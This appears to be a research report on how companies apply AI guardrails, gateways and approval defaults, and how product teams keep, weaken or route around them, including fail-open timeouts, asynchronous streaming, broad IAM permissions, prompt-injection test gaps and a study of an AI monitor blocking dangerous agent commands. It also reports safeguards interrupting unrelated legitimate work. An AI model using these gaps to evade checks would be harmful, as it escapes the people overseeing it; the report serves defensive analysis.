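Newer models aren't always harder to misuse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four model families and measured how often attacks produced harmful responses. Between generations, the attack success rate rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude remained the least harmful family and Pixtral the most harmful, so upgrading within a family may matter less than choosing which family to use.

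Many filters are themselves models, and they can drift in the same way. The nearest evidence comes from *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which examined models that judge whether search results are relevant. When Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the regression rate, which measures judgements that got worse, was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another that used a rubric. These models judged relevance rather than safety, but a platform team that changes the model behind a filter has the same reason to retest the filter with its own prompt.

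The usual remedy is to pin the version, which means asking the supplier for one exact version of the model instead of the latest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning and running a set of tests after every update. Even a pinned model may not be perfectly stable. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests the supplier may have silently changed the model, but a model's output also varies between runs, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

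Pinning also can't last, because suppliers eventually retire old models. A filter pinned to last year's version behaves predictably, but it misses every later improvement, including any against new attacks. These studies don't count how many products run an outdated filter.

### Prompts that teams copy and edit

Developers also edit the prompts themselves. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida et al., 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects up to August 2024. Of the edits to a particular part of a prompt, 60% concerned instructions and constraints. Most of these edits added or reworded an instruction, but 13% removed one. The study doesn't report how many of the removed instructions were about safety.

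A later developer would often struggle to find out why an instruction was removed. Only 21.9% of the commit messages (the notes developers attach to code changes) mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Update prompts". The researchers tried to test the effect of documented prompt changes in 101 projects, but only seven had suitable tests or example inputs.

Edits can also introduce contradictions into a prompt. One developer reduced the chunk size in a code-generation instruction from 400 lines to 150, but left "the next 400 lines" in a later instruction. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed only 15 contradictions, so they seem to be uncommon, at least within a single prompt. A shared prompt creates more opportunities for them, because the platform team may add a rule without knowing what each product team has written underneath.

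Teams copy prompts. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) found duplicate prompts in 22 of 92 repositories. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. About half the text in a prompt from Tencent's CodeBuddy also appeared in the prompt of Cline, another coding assistant. Most of the 407 prompts are leaked or reconstructed, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

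Anthropic's published prompts are more reliable evidence of how fast an original can change. Over 12 releases of the prompt for its Claude Sonnet models, Anthropic added or removed an average of about 1,300 words per release. The prompts for five recent models average about 3,100 words, so a copy could differ substantially from the current version after only a few releases.

### Templates and gateways

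Suppose all of the retailer's 100 products began from one template, and the platform team adds an important rule to it. If the retailer starts 20 products a year, closes none and never updates the old ones, the share with the rule after *t* years is

20*t* / (100 + 20*t*)

This is 17% after one year and only 38% after three. If the rule is in the gateway instead, every product that uses the gateway gets the rule the same day.

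But the gateway also delivers mistakes the same day. A badly worded rule in a template affects only new products, whereas in a gateway it could make ninety products refuse legitimate refunds at once. A model upgrade in the gateway carries the same risk, and the studies of model changes suggest that some products will get worse even when the average improves. The platform team can limit the damage by starting with a few products, or by logging what a new filter would have blocked before it blocks anything, as Google did with Trusted Types. If the team lets each product pin its own filter version, old versions will accumulate in the gateway too.

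A gateway also makes drift easier to measure. Like Google's shared entry point, it can record which model, prompt and filter version handled each request, whereas the platform team would have to search for each copy of a template. Both miss products that call a model by another route. Google can find some of these by combining Security Signals with its records of calls between internal services, which show which web pages depend on generative AI. A product that calls an outside supplier directly might not appear in such records.

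## Which safeguards do AI platforms switch on, and who can switch them off?

When a customer asks the retailer's assistant for a refund, the request can pass through seven steps. A company may leave some out or arrange them differently.

| Step | What happens | If the step fails or times out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The gateway confirms which product is calling and which models it may use | The gateway normally refuses the request |
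| Input filter | A guardrail looks for personal data, harmful content or attempts to hijack the model | The gateway refuses the request or sends it on unchecked, depending on a setting |
| Standard instructions | The gateway or wrapper adds the company's rules to the product's prompt | The model may answer without the rules |
| Model | The model drafts a reply or asks to use a tool, such as the refund system | The gateway returns an error or tries another model, which may behave differently |
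| Output filter | A guardrail checks the draft | The same choice as for the input filter, but the customer may already have read part of the reply |
| Tool-call check | Software compares the proposed refund with the company's rules | The refund should wait, and a second attempt must not pay twice |
| Log | The gateway records the exchange and the filters' verdicts | The customer may get a reply that leaves no record |

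Suppose the assistant's team also runs a nightly job that summarises complaints, using a supplier's key left over from a prototype. The job skips every step in the table, so no filter removes personal data, the prompt lacks the company's rules, and the gateway's log has no record of the job.

### When a check is late

Many guardrails are models or remote services, so they can be slow or unavailable. MuleSoft sells gateway software that can send text to Amazon's guardrails for checking. By default it waits 5 seconds for a verdict, and an administrator can set the wait from 1 to 30 seconds. If no verdict arrives, the gateway rejects the request (known as failing closed), unless the optional "Fail Open" setting is on, which lets the text through unchecked. API7's similar gateway has the same setting, which is off in its sample configuration.

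Suppose the retailer's products handle 200,000 requests a day and the check times out on one in a thousand. Each day, 200 customers get an error message if the check fails closed, or 200 unchecked requests reach a model if it fails open. Long messages may be overrepresented among these requests because they usually take longer to check, and an attacker may be able to cause a timeout by padding a message. A platform team that chooses to fail open therefore needs to limit message length and count the unchecked requests.

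A guardrail can also be on without blocking anything. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a detection-only mode that lets administrators study false alarms before enforcing a new rule. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar mode. Both modes are sensible for a trial, but if nobody ends the trial, a dashboard may still list the product as having a guardrail. By default, Kong's guardrail checks only the input, so a team has to change a setting to check the model's replies.

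### Showing text before the filter has finished

Chat products often stream a reply, showing each piece as the model writes it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter such a reply. In the default, synchronous mode, the guardrail checks each piece before the customer sees it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the customer gets each piece immediately while the check runs in the background. If the guardrail finds a problem, it blocks the rest of the reply, but the customer may already have read the problem text. The guardrail also can't mask personal data in this mode.

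If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the check takes 0.4 seconds, the customer sees about 20 tokens before the check finishes, which is enough to include someone else's phone number.

A developer can select asynchronous mode with one line in the product's request, without editing the guardrail. This opts the product out of part of the protection, and a platform team that checks only the guardrail's settings won't notice.

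### Checking actions as well as words

A content filter won't stop false refunds, so the check has to happen when the model tries to use the refund system.

AWS's gateway for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) can make such checks. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer writes a rule that sets how high the guardrail's confidence score must be before the gateway blocks a request. The gateway runs the guardrail, compares the score with that threshold, and allows or denies the request. The developer tested this with violent content, but the retailer could put a rule about refunds in the same place.

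AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview on 1 December 2026, is meant to give stronger assurance. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that customers define rules for their agents and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that this claim covers whether the rules are enforced, not whether they are right. If the retailer's rule caps a refund at the price of the order but doesn't exclude orders already refunded, the service would still enforce the incomplete rule as written.

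### What the cloud providers switch on

Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, Foundry, filters text by default. The filters rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by severity, and block anything rated medium or high in both prompts and replies. The default protection also covers some copyrighted material and attempts to hijack the model. Microsoft says it applies to all models except audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If the retailer's voice service uses Whisper, these filters don't check the customer's words until another model receives the transcript.

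Any customer can change the severity threshold without Microsoft's approval. If the assistant's team set it to high, medium-severity content would pass. Switching the filters partly or fully off does need approval, and Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers". According to its documentation as of December 2025, other customers could not become managed customers, so in effect they had to keep blocking high-severity content. If the retailer's platform team wants a stricter minimum than Microsoft's, it has to control who can edit the filters.

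Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers call models from several suppliers, does almost the opposite, since its guardrails do nothing until a customer sets them up. According to Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*, even then anyone with direct access to a model could call it without a guardrail. AWS later added a permission rule, in March 2025, that rejects requests without a specified guardrail (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). A second control, which became generally available on 3 April 2026, lets a central administrator apply a guardrail automatically to every Bedrock call in an organisation (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026).

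This second control sets a minimum that product teams can't weaken. If the retailer sets a guardrail for the whole company, another for the customer-service department's account and a third in the assistant's own requests, all three run. Where they differ, the strictest setting applies, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). Product teams can't edit the central guardrail, because the policy names a fixed, numbered version. Protections can also become outdated as a result, because an improved guardrail has no effect until an administrator updates the version number in the policy.

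Administrators can leave gaps in this baseline. Bedrock lets a product mark which parts of a prompt the guardrail should check, and the administrator chooses whether the guardrail follows those marks. If the assistant's team marks only the customer's message, a hostile instruction hidden in a courier's delivery note could go unchecked. In its January 2026 preview documentation, AWS advised administrators to set this option to `ignore`, which makes the guardrail check everything, but the sample policy directly below set it to `honor`. Many Android developers copied sample code, and an administrator who did the same here would have let product teams narrow the check.

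AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* describes a safer arrangement, in which the guardrail checks everything unless the administrator chooses otherwise. But its sample, too, is looser than the default, because it checks only the parts of a product's standing instructions that the product has marked. If nothing is marked, it checks none of them.

Google offers two separate kinds of protection, the Gemini models' own safeguards and Model Armor. According to Google's developer documentation, the adjustable safety filters for the Gemini 2.5 models of 2025 were off unless a developer set a threshold, although a few protections, such as those for child safety, always stayed on. This default was looser than that of early Gemini models, which blocked content with a medium or higher probability of harm. Google may have changed the default again for Gemini 4. Model Armor's floor settings bind a product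 team only if that team can't edit them.

OpenAI provides moderation as a separate service. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a classifier that flags hate speech, harassment and other violations. Calling the model does not run this service, so developers who want it must call it themselves and decide what their product should do with a flagged message.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

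Anthropic sells the same model under two names, which lets it vary the safeguards without training a second model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a safeguard as it worked in June 2026. When a question touched on certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead of Fable. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the questions were harmless. As a result, a prompt that a product team wrote and tested for one model sometimes runs on another.

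The safeguards also reduce Fable's performance on ordinary work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The safeguards had interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also began to let all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities, but kept blocking some harmless uses as a safety margin. Customers received these looser settings automatically with the new version. They can't switch off the remaining safeguards themselves, and those safeguards don't cover the assistant's refunds.

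### How the defaults compare

| Safeguard | If nobody acts | Who can weaken it | Strength for a product team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry filters | On | Any customer can change the threshold, but Microsoft must approve switching off | Free opt-out for the threshold, approval for switching off |
| Bedrock Guardrails alone | Off | The product team | Available on request |
| Bedrock Guardrails with an organisation policy | Off until an administrator creates the policy | Central administrators | Floor |
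| Gemini's adjustable filters | Off for Gemini 2.5 | The product team | Available on request |
| Model Armor floor settings | Off until an administrator sets them | Anyone with permission to edit them | Floor, or free opt-out if the product team has permission |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Off | The product team | Available on request |
| Claude Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards | On | Anthropic, by granting access to Mythos | Opt-out by approval |

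Which provider has the safer default depends partly on whether the customer has a platform team. Microsoft filters more than Amazon if the customer leaves the settings unchanged. But an active central administrator can set a minimum level of filtering on Amazon that is harder for teams to weaken, because Microsoft's standard controls let each team with editing rights loosen the threshold.

A team could technically bypass any of these safeguards by reaching a model another way. Even Amazon's minimum safeguards apply only to calls through Bedrock, so the retailer's nightly job could use its leftover key to call another supplier directly.

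### Gateways that companies built themselves

Some companies, such as Uber and Grab, build their own shared layer, partly so that one set of rules can cover models from several suppliers. IBM's version, OneShield, has been part of the company's internal platform for AI models and data since late 2023.

OneShield sends a prompt or reply to several small detectors at once. Some classify the text, for instance as hateful or as encouraging self-harm. Others find personal data or compare the text with confidential documents and trusted sources. A separate program, the policy manager, collects their results and lets the text through, masks part of it or blocks it.

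Separating detection from action lets IBM write rules that combine several findings. A policy might allow a person's name or mildly offensive language on its own, but block a sentence that contains both. IBM can also apply different privacy rules in Europe and California without changing the detectors.

OneShield typically handles thousands of requests a day from people and programs. DeLuca and colleagues don't report how many teams or products send them. A single busy product could generate that many, so the figure shows that the system works in daily use but not that it has spread widely.

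The policy manager has to wait for the slowest detector, which checks for personal data. DeLuca and colleagues report that this check takes an average of 0.521 milliseconds for prompts of up to 150 tokens, and that the time grows in proportion to the prompt's length. That is surprisingly fast for the slowest part of a system that includes neural networks, and the unit may be a mistake for seconds. A prompt of 3,000 tokens would take about 10 milliseconds to check on the published figure, but about 10 seconds if the unit should be seconds. The delays from Uber's filter were closer to 10 seconds than to 10 milliseconds.

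IBM also used OneShield outside the company, on InstructLab, an open-source project where anyone can propose training data for a model. A bot checked each proposal and held suspicious ones for human review. Reviewers confirmed possible violations of the project's code of conduct in 8.25% (about 100) of more than 1,200 proposals. The bot could check every new proposal because they all arrived through one repository, whereas a company's products have no shared entry point unless someone builds one.

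### Turning the preferred route into the only one

A company can do this in three ways, each of which leaves different gaps.

A platform can withhold suppliers' keys, as Grab does by giving product teams only internal keys. Developers can't accidentally call a supplier with a key they never had. But anyone with a payment card may be able to open a new account, and old keys keep working until somebody cancels them, which is why the retailer's nightly job still runs.

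The platform team can use a firewall to block connections to model suppliers unless they come from the gateway. A nightly job that bypasses the gateway then fails, even though its key is still valid. This works only on networks the company controls, which may not include a developer's home computer or the cloud account of a newly acquired business. The team also has to keep its list of suppliers current, or block all outside addresses except approved ones, which is stricter but will interrupt more legitimate work.

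It can also write the guardrail into the permission to use a model. In simplified form, the rule on Bedrock looks like this:

```
ALLOW  bedrock:InvokeModel
ONLY IF  bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier = "retailer-guardrail"
```

The rule makes AWS reject any request that doesn't specify the required guardrail, so product teams have to update their code before the rule takes effect. The organisation-wide policy adds the guardrail without code changes, which makes it easier to apply to old products.

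A broad permission can undo the rule because AWS generally adds an application's permissions together. If another policy allows the same call without the condition, the call succeeds. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automatic check for policies that permit model calls without requiring a guardrail, including those that use an asterisk to permit every Bedrock action or every action on AWS. A developer may have written such a policy for convenience years before the company used AI. Administrators can prevent unguarded calls more reliably with a rule that explicitly denies them, because on AWS a denial overrides any permission.

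These controls work best together. If the nightly job runs on Bedrock, the organisation-wide policy will filter its text without its team having to do anything. If the job calls another supplier directly, only cancelling its key or blocking its network path will stop it.

The identity check also has to distinguish one product from another. KBY Technologies advises administrators to list every program that calls a model through Bedrock and record the role (set of permissions) each one uses. If ten of the retailer's products share a role, an exception for one applies to all ten, and the log may not show which product made a harmful request.

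Companies have reasons besides safety to send all their AI requests through one gateway. Amazon's new Bedrock Gateway lets administrators choose which models people may use and limit how much they spend, and it blocks requests over the limit before they reach a model (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). The gateway is in limited preview, and a spending limit doesn't check what a model writes. But a finance department that wants a single gateway to control spending may be a useful ally for a safety team that wants one too.

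### What product teams pay for a floor

A guardrail that checks text before releasing it delays every reply, including the great majority that are harmless. Running detectors in parallel shortens the delay, but never below the time the slowest detector takes.

A floor can also restrict the choice of models. Bedrock's guardrails don't support embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. Under an organisation-wide policy, a call to one produces an error unless the administrator has exempted that model. An exemption applies to the whole guardrail, not just part of it. Guardrails are also regional, so the administrator has to create one in every region where the company wants the floor.

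Because the strictest setting applies, it can be hard to grant one product a reasonable exception. For example, a team that reads abusive messages to protect staff needs a model to process the language that a company-wide filter blocks. To relax the filter for only that team, the administrator has to put that team's account under a different central guardrail, which someone must then maintain.

Amazon charges for each guardrail that runs. If the company, department and product guardrails contain the same filters, screening a message with all three costs about three times as much as with one. The checks also count towards the product account's usage limits, so a busy product could reach its limit because of a guardrail that the central team chose.

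The platform team has to support every product that depends on its settings. On Bedrock, a mistake in the central guardrail's identifier makes every model call in the affected accounts fail. AWS recommends starting with a few accounts, testing that they can use the guardrail, and explaining the policy to the teams before extending it to more accounts. The assistant's developers will need to know whom to contact when a refund reply disappears and how long an answer should take.

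## Do product teams keep these safeguards or go around them?

Uber, Grab, Atlassian and IBM have described their AI platforms in some detail, including the number of teams, use cases or requests on them. None of the four companies reports what share of teams weakened a safeguard or what share of products call a model outside the platform. Opt-out and bypass rates for AI products inside a company are therefore still missing.

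The available evidence is less direct. Researchers have searched open-source AI agents for safeguards and interviewed teams that run agents at work. According to figures published by Anthropic, many users of its coding agent switched off a safety default that kept interrupting them. There is much less data on filters that work silently.

### Safeguards in open-source agents

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, nearly half of them coding tools. All had at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The researchers read each project's code, settings, tests and documentation and recorded the safeguards they found.

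In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent had several ways to perform the same kind of action. For example, it might be able to delete a file with a file tool, a typed command or a plug-in. The first three rows of the table cover those 152 projects, and the rest cover all 157.

| Safeguard or test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation before powerful actions | 142 of 152 (93%) |
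| Sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits damage | 106 of 152 (70%) |
| Rules on which actions the agent may take | 101 of 152 (66%) |
| Ordinary software tests | 137 of 157 (87%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 of 157 (61%) |
| Tests for prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 of 157 (5%) |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which text from outside might influence a later action. Across the whole study, eight projects had tests for such attacks, so at least 37 of the 45 had none.

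Most of these projects already had some form of approval, so a shared platform that supplied another approval step might save work without adding much protection. Nearly all of them lacked prompt-injection tests, which a platform could supply. But Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a safeguard existed, not whether it worked, so a platform might still help by replacing a poor approval step with a good one.

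A safeguard may also cover one way of carrying out an action but miss another. In 123 projects, Dai and colleagues found a possible path from a checked action to the same action in a different mode, such as an automatic run. Suppose the retailer's assistant asks an employee to approve each refund during the day, but a scheduled job can issue refunds overnight without approval. The researchers treat these paths as places to review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

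The study can't provide an opt-out rate because the projects' developers mostly chose their own safeguards and had no company default to keep or reject. Developers who build agents on commercial platforms often have to choose their own safeguards too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the documentation for 30 deployed agents, found that consumer agents came with built-in guardrails, while platforms for building agents left them to the user. The documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise agents described options for setting up guardrails but no sandbox. On the scale of five strengths, such guardrails count as available on request. The survey found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents, though some of these may have had undocumented ones.

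### Instructions that developers copy and leave alone

Coding agents also read instructions from files that developers keep beside their code, such as which libraries to use or which folders to avoid. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) collected 6,145 of these configuration files from a search of 10,008 public repositories. About 10% were exact copies of a file in an unrelated repository, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations.

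Developers had not edited 58% of the instruction files since first saving them, partly because many of the files were new. Adjusted for age, the files still changed only 0.4 times a month, compared with 0.6 for the files that control automatic builds in the same repositories. An unedited instruction file, like a copied prompt, can become outdated when the model changes.

Madatha found that fewer than 1% of the agent files declared any limit on the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of the automatic-build files. This is Madatha's most alarming figure, but also the least reliable. The program that searched for these declarations found only 31 genuine cases, and Madatha calls the program fragile. Developers may also put permissions elsewhere. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) distinguishes the settings files that grant permissions from the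 files that guide an agent's work, and some developers keep their settings in a separate personal repository.

As with the Android configuration files, a missing declaration may just mean that the developer kept the default. Madatha has also built a tool for managing these files and so has an interest in showing that they need it.

### What teams say about their priorities

Interviews can cover products whose code is private. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, and surveyed people working on another 86 such systems. The teams came from startups and large companies, in fields including banking and healthcare.

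Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own agent software, with direct calls to a model, instead of using an outside framework. With only 20 teams, the true share among similar companies could be from about 62% to 97%. In the survey, by contrast, 61% of respondents used a framework. The interviewed teams wanted flexibility and simpler code, and some worked for companies whose security policies prohibited certain outside libraries.

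Teams in this study that made direct calls weren't necessarily bypassing their employer's safeguards. Pan and colleagues asked whether teams used an outside framework, and a team without one can still send its requests through its employer's gateway. But a team that stops using a framework loses any checks the framework supplied and has to rebuild the ones it wants. Two of the teams had moved from a framework to their own code.

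When Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents for their top development priority, 38% chose technical performance, which included reliability, 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance. In the interviews, teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, found the same ranking in ordinary software, where 22 of 26 participants considered security important but less so than functionality. One developer gave the order as "functionality, performance, security".

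Despite this ranking, many teams limited what their agents could do, which improved both reliability and security. One team let its agent write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system, and put a wrapper between the agent and the company's production systems. Another gave its agent only the permissions of the employee using it. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

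In five of the 20 cases, connecting an agent to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the company could use it. These teams apparently accepted the limits rather than break the rules. However, they had working products and permission to talk to researchers, and a team that had quietly gone around its employer's rules would have had good reason to decline the interview.

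Few of the interviewed teams rank governance first, which is a reason to expect pressure on safeguards, but the interviews don't show how many teams remove or bypass them. The interviews also date from 2025, when agents could do less. A team has more reason to remove a rule that stops its agent every ten steps when the agent can work for hours.

### What a company's review figures leave out

Companies with formal reviews can count how many products go through review. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative-AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft also reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare. More than 30% of these involved agents or similar autonomous features.

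These numbers are large, but calculating a coverage rate also requires the number of products that should have been reviewed. Microsoft's 2,500 reviews would cover about 96% of its generative-AI releases that year if its teams prepared 2,600, but only half if they prepared 5,000. The count also can't show whether a team weakened a filter after its review.

Microsoft has made its review easier to start. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and the system sends them the requirements that fit its level of risk. This should make teams less tempted to avoid the review, much as Netflix's lighter review made Wall-E attractive. But the requirements depend on the answers, so a team that describes a risky product as simple could receive too few. Microsoft has added quality checks on how the system sorts products.

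Training figures are even weaker evidence that teams keep safeguards. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees completed the latest edition of its business-conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, but an employee can finish the course and still ship a product without a filter.

Surveys of unapproved AI use at work need similar care. An employee of the retailer who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account may leak private data, but hasn't put an unfiltered model into a product. The assistant's developers bypass the platform only if they ship a feature that calls a model by another route. A survey question about using unapproved AI tools covers both, and because far more people use chatbots than build products, most "yes" answers will probably be about chatbots.

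### The empty sections of model cards

One comparison that has been measured is documentation, a safeguard that a template can prompt developers to write but can't write for them. Developers who share AI models on the public site Hugging Face can describe them in model cards, which are documents with suggested sections on topics such as training, evaluation and limitations.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of these model cards. Most models with many downloads had one. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

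A likely reason is that developers already know how they trained a model, whereas an honest section on limitations may require new tests and may discourage people from using the model. So the template spread the document's format more successfully than the work needed to complete the sections that matter most for safety. If the retailer's project template contains the heading "Known risks", its platform team should expect some product teams to leave it blank. A filter in the gateway can't fail in this way because the product team doesn't have to fill anything in.

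Popular projects may do better. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML*, a companion study of 7,433 cards for datasets on the same site, found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded had every suggested section filled in, and that completion varied with popularity. Counting every card equally therefore understates how often users see a complete one. Popularity may bring more staff and scrutiny, but some of the most popular apps in Oltrogge and colleagues' Android data had still weakened the safe default.

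Both Hugging Face studies describe an open site that independent developers use. An employer could require a completed card before release, but that might produce more text without more testing.

### When coding-agent users stop approving

The closest figures to an opt-out rate for an AI safeguard come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They describe individual users, not product teams. Unlike a content filter, the safeguard mainly protects the user's own files and systems.

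For most of its history, Claude Code by default required a user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. A user could approve each request, write a rule that allowed certain commands in advance, or choose a mode called `bypassPermissions`, which skips the requests. Despite its name, this built-in mode is a way to opt out of the safeguard rather than bypass it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose with experience and was above 40% by roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and intervened when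 necessary.

Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual build-up of trust. But in the text that The Greek Courier reproduces, it also notes that users had to change a setting to avoid manual approval, so some may have wanted more independence from the start and taken a while to set it up. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who leave early.

By the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips approvals, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

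Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to allow some commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed more than they appeared to. For example, a rule that allows every Python command also allows Python programs that delete files or send data to a stranger. Like many Android developers, these users had made a blanket exception to remove a specific annoyance.

Keeping the default didn't necessarily mean using it well. Users approved 97% of the requests. A high rate was to be expected because most requests were probably harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them closely.

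To test how much attention people paid, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding tasks. At one point in each session, the software showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

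Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The overlap is informative:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester review every action after auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. But the testers might have been more alert if auto mode had first removed most of the routine requests. They were also working on the study's code, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

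These results can be combined into a rough estimate of what the old default achieved. If all the sessions that didn't start in the skip-approval mode had relied on manual approval, and users had been as attentive as the testers, then

0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 0.10

and manual approval would have stopped about 10% of clearly dangerous commands. With auto mode, even if half of all sessions opted out, the remaining half would stop about 45%. The real figures will differ, since some sessions already used other protections. But the example shows why a platform team should consider effectiveness before it tries to reduce opt-outs. Forcing everyone to keep manual approval would have raised the estimate only from 10% to 13.6%.

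On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Enterprise customers initially had to switch it on. Users who had chosen another default might be asked once whether to change it. In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores users' old rules that are broad enough to let any program run, so those rules don't weaken the new default.

Gusto, a payroll-software company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Since mid-May, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose these two customers as examples to promote the feature, and gives no opt-out rate for either. The usage figures also predate the new default, so they can't show whether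 fewer people now skip the checks.

### Does cost or risk decide who leaves?

There are two plausible accounts of which AI product teams opt out of a shared safeguard. In the first, teams usually keep a default safeguard unless it makes their work harder, so the teams it burdens most are the most likely to opt out. In the second, launch deadlines, false alarms and new model features lead the teams with the riskiest products to opt out first. The two accounts make different predictions, though they overlap because the safeguard may also be harder to work with in a risky product.

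| | If cost alone decides | If the riskiest teams leave first |
|---|---|---|
| A silent, fast filter | Almost everyone keeps it | Most teams keep it, but the few that leave have risky products |
| A safeguard becomes less disruptive | Opt-outs fall across all products | Teams with deadlines or new features still leave |
| Products that have left | Those the safeguard slows or breaks, whatever their risk | Mainly ambitious products that customers use or that can take actions |

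Claude Code's users fit well with the explanation that people drop safeguards that disrupt their work. They faced frequent interruptions, and many turned them off. In ordinary software, Android developers overwhelmingly kept a certificate default that hardly affected their apps, but often reversed the one that could break connections. We don't know how risky each user's or developer's work was in either case, so those doing the riskiest work may also have been the most likely to drop the safeguards.

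How much a filter burdens a product team depends on the filter. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which recommends its publisher's own guardrail among others, measured delays from under 0.1 seconds for light filters to 3.7 seconds for some slower ones, and almost eight seconds for a large model that reasoned about each request. Filters also differed in how often they blocked harmless text that looked dangerous, so even a fast filter can cause problems for the team.

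A few seconds of delay matter little for many agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. But five of the 20 interviewed teams needed an immediate response, and delay was the main obstacle to deployment for those with voice agents. The retailer's voice service, which talks directly to customers, would be in this group.

The interviews offer some evidence that the riskiest teams keep protections in place. Teams whose agents served outside customers used particularly strict workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and human approval at critical steps. Their prompts also tended to be the longest because they included extensive guardrails. A team like this might leave the shared platform and still protect its customers with its own safeguards. The platform's records would show a bypass, even though the team's product might be safer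 than those still on the platform.

There is even less evidence on new model features. The interviewed teams tested the most powerful models they could get and chose the one that performed best, so they could plausibly bypass a gateway that takes months to add a new model. But some teams kept old models running because an upgrade had broken their agents, and a slow gateway could be an advantage for them.

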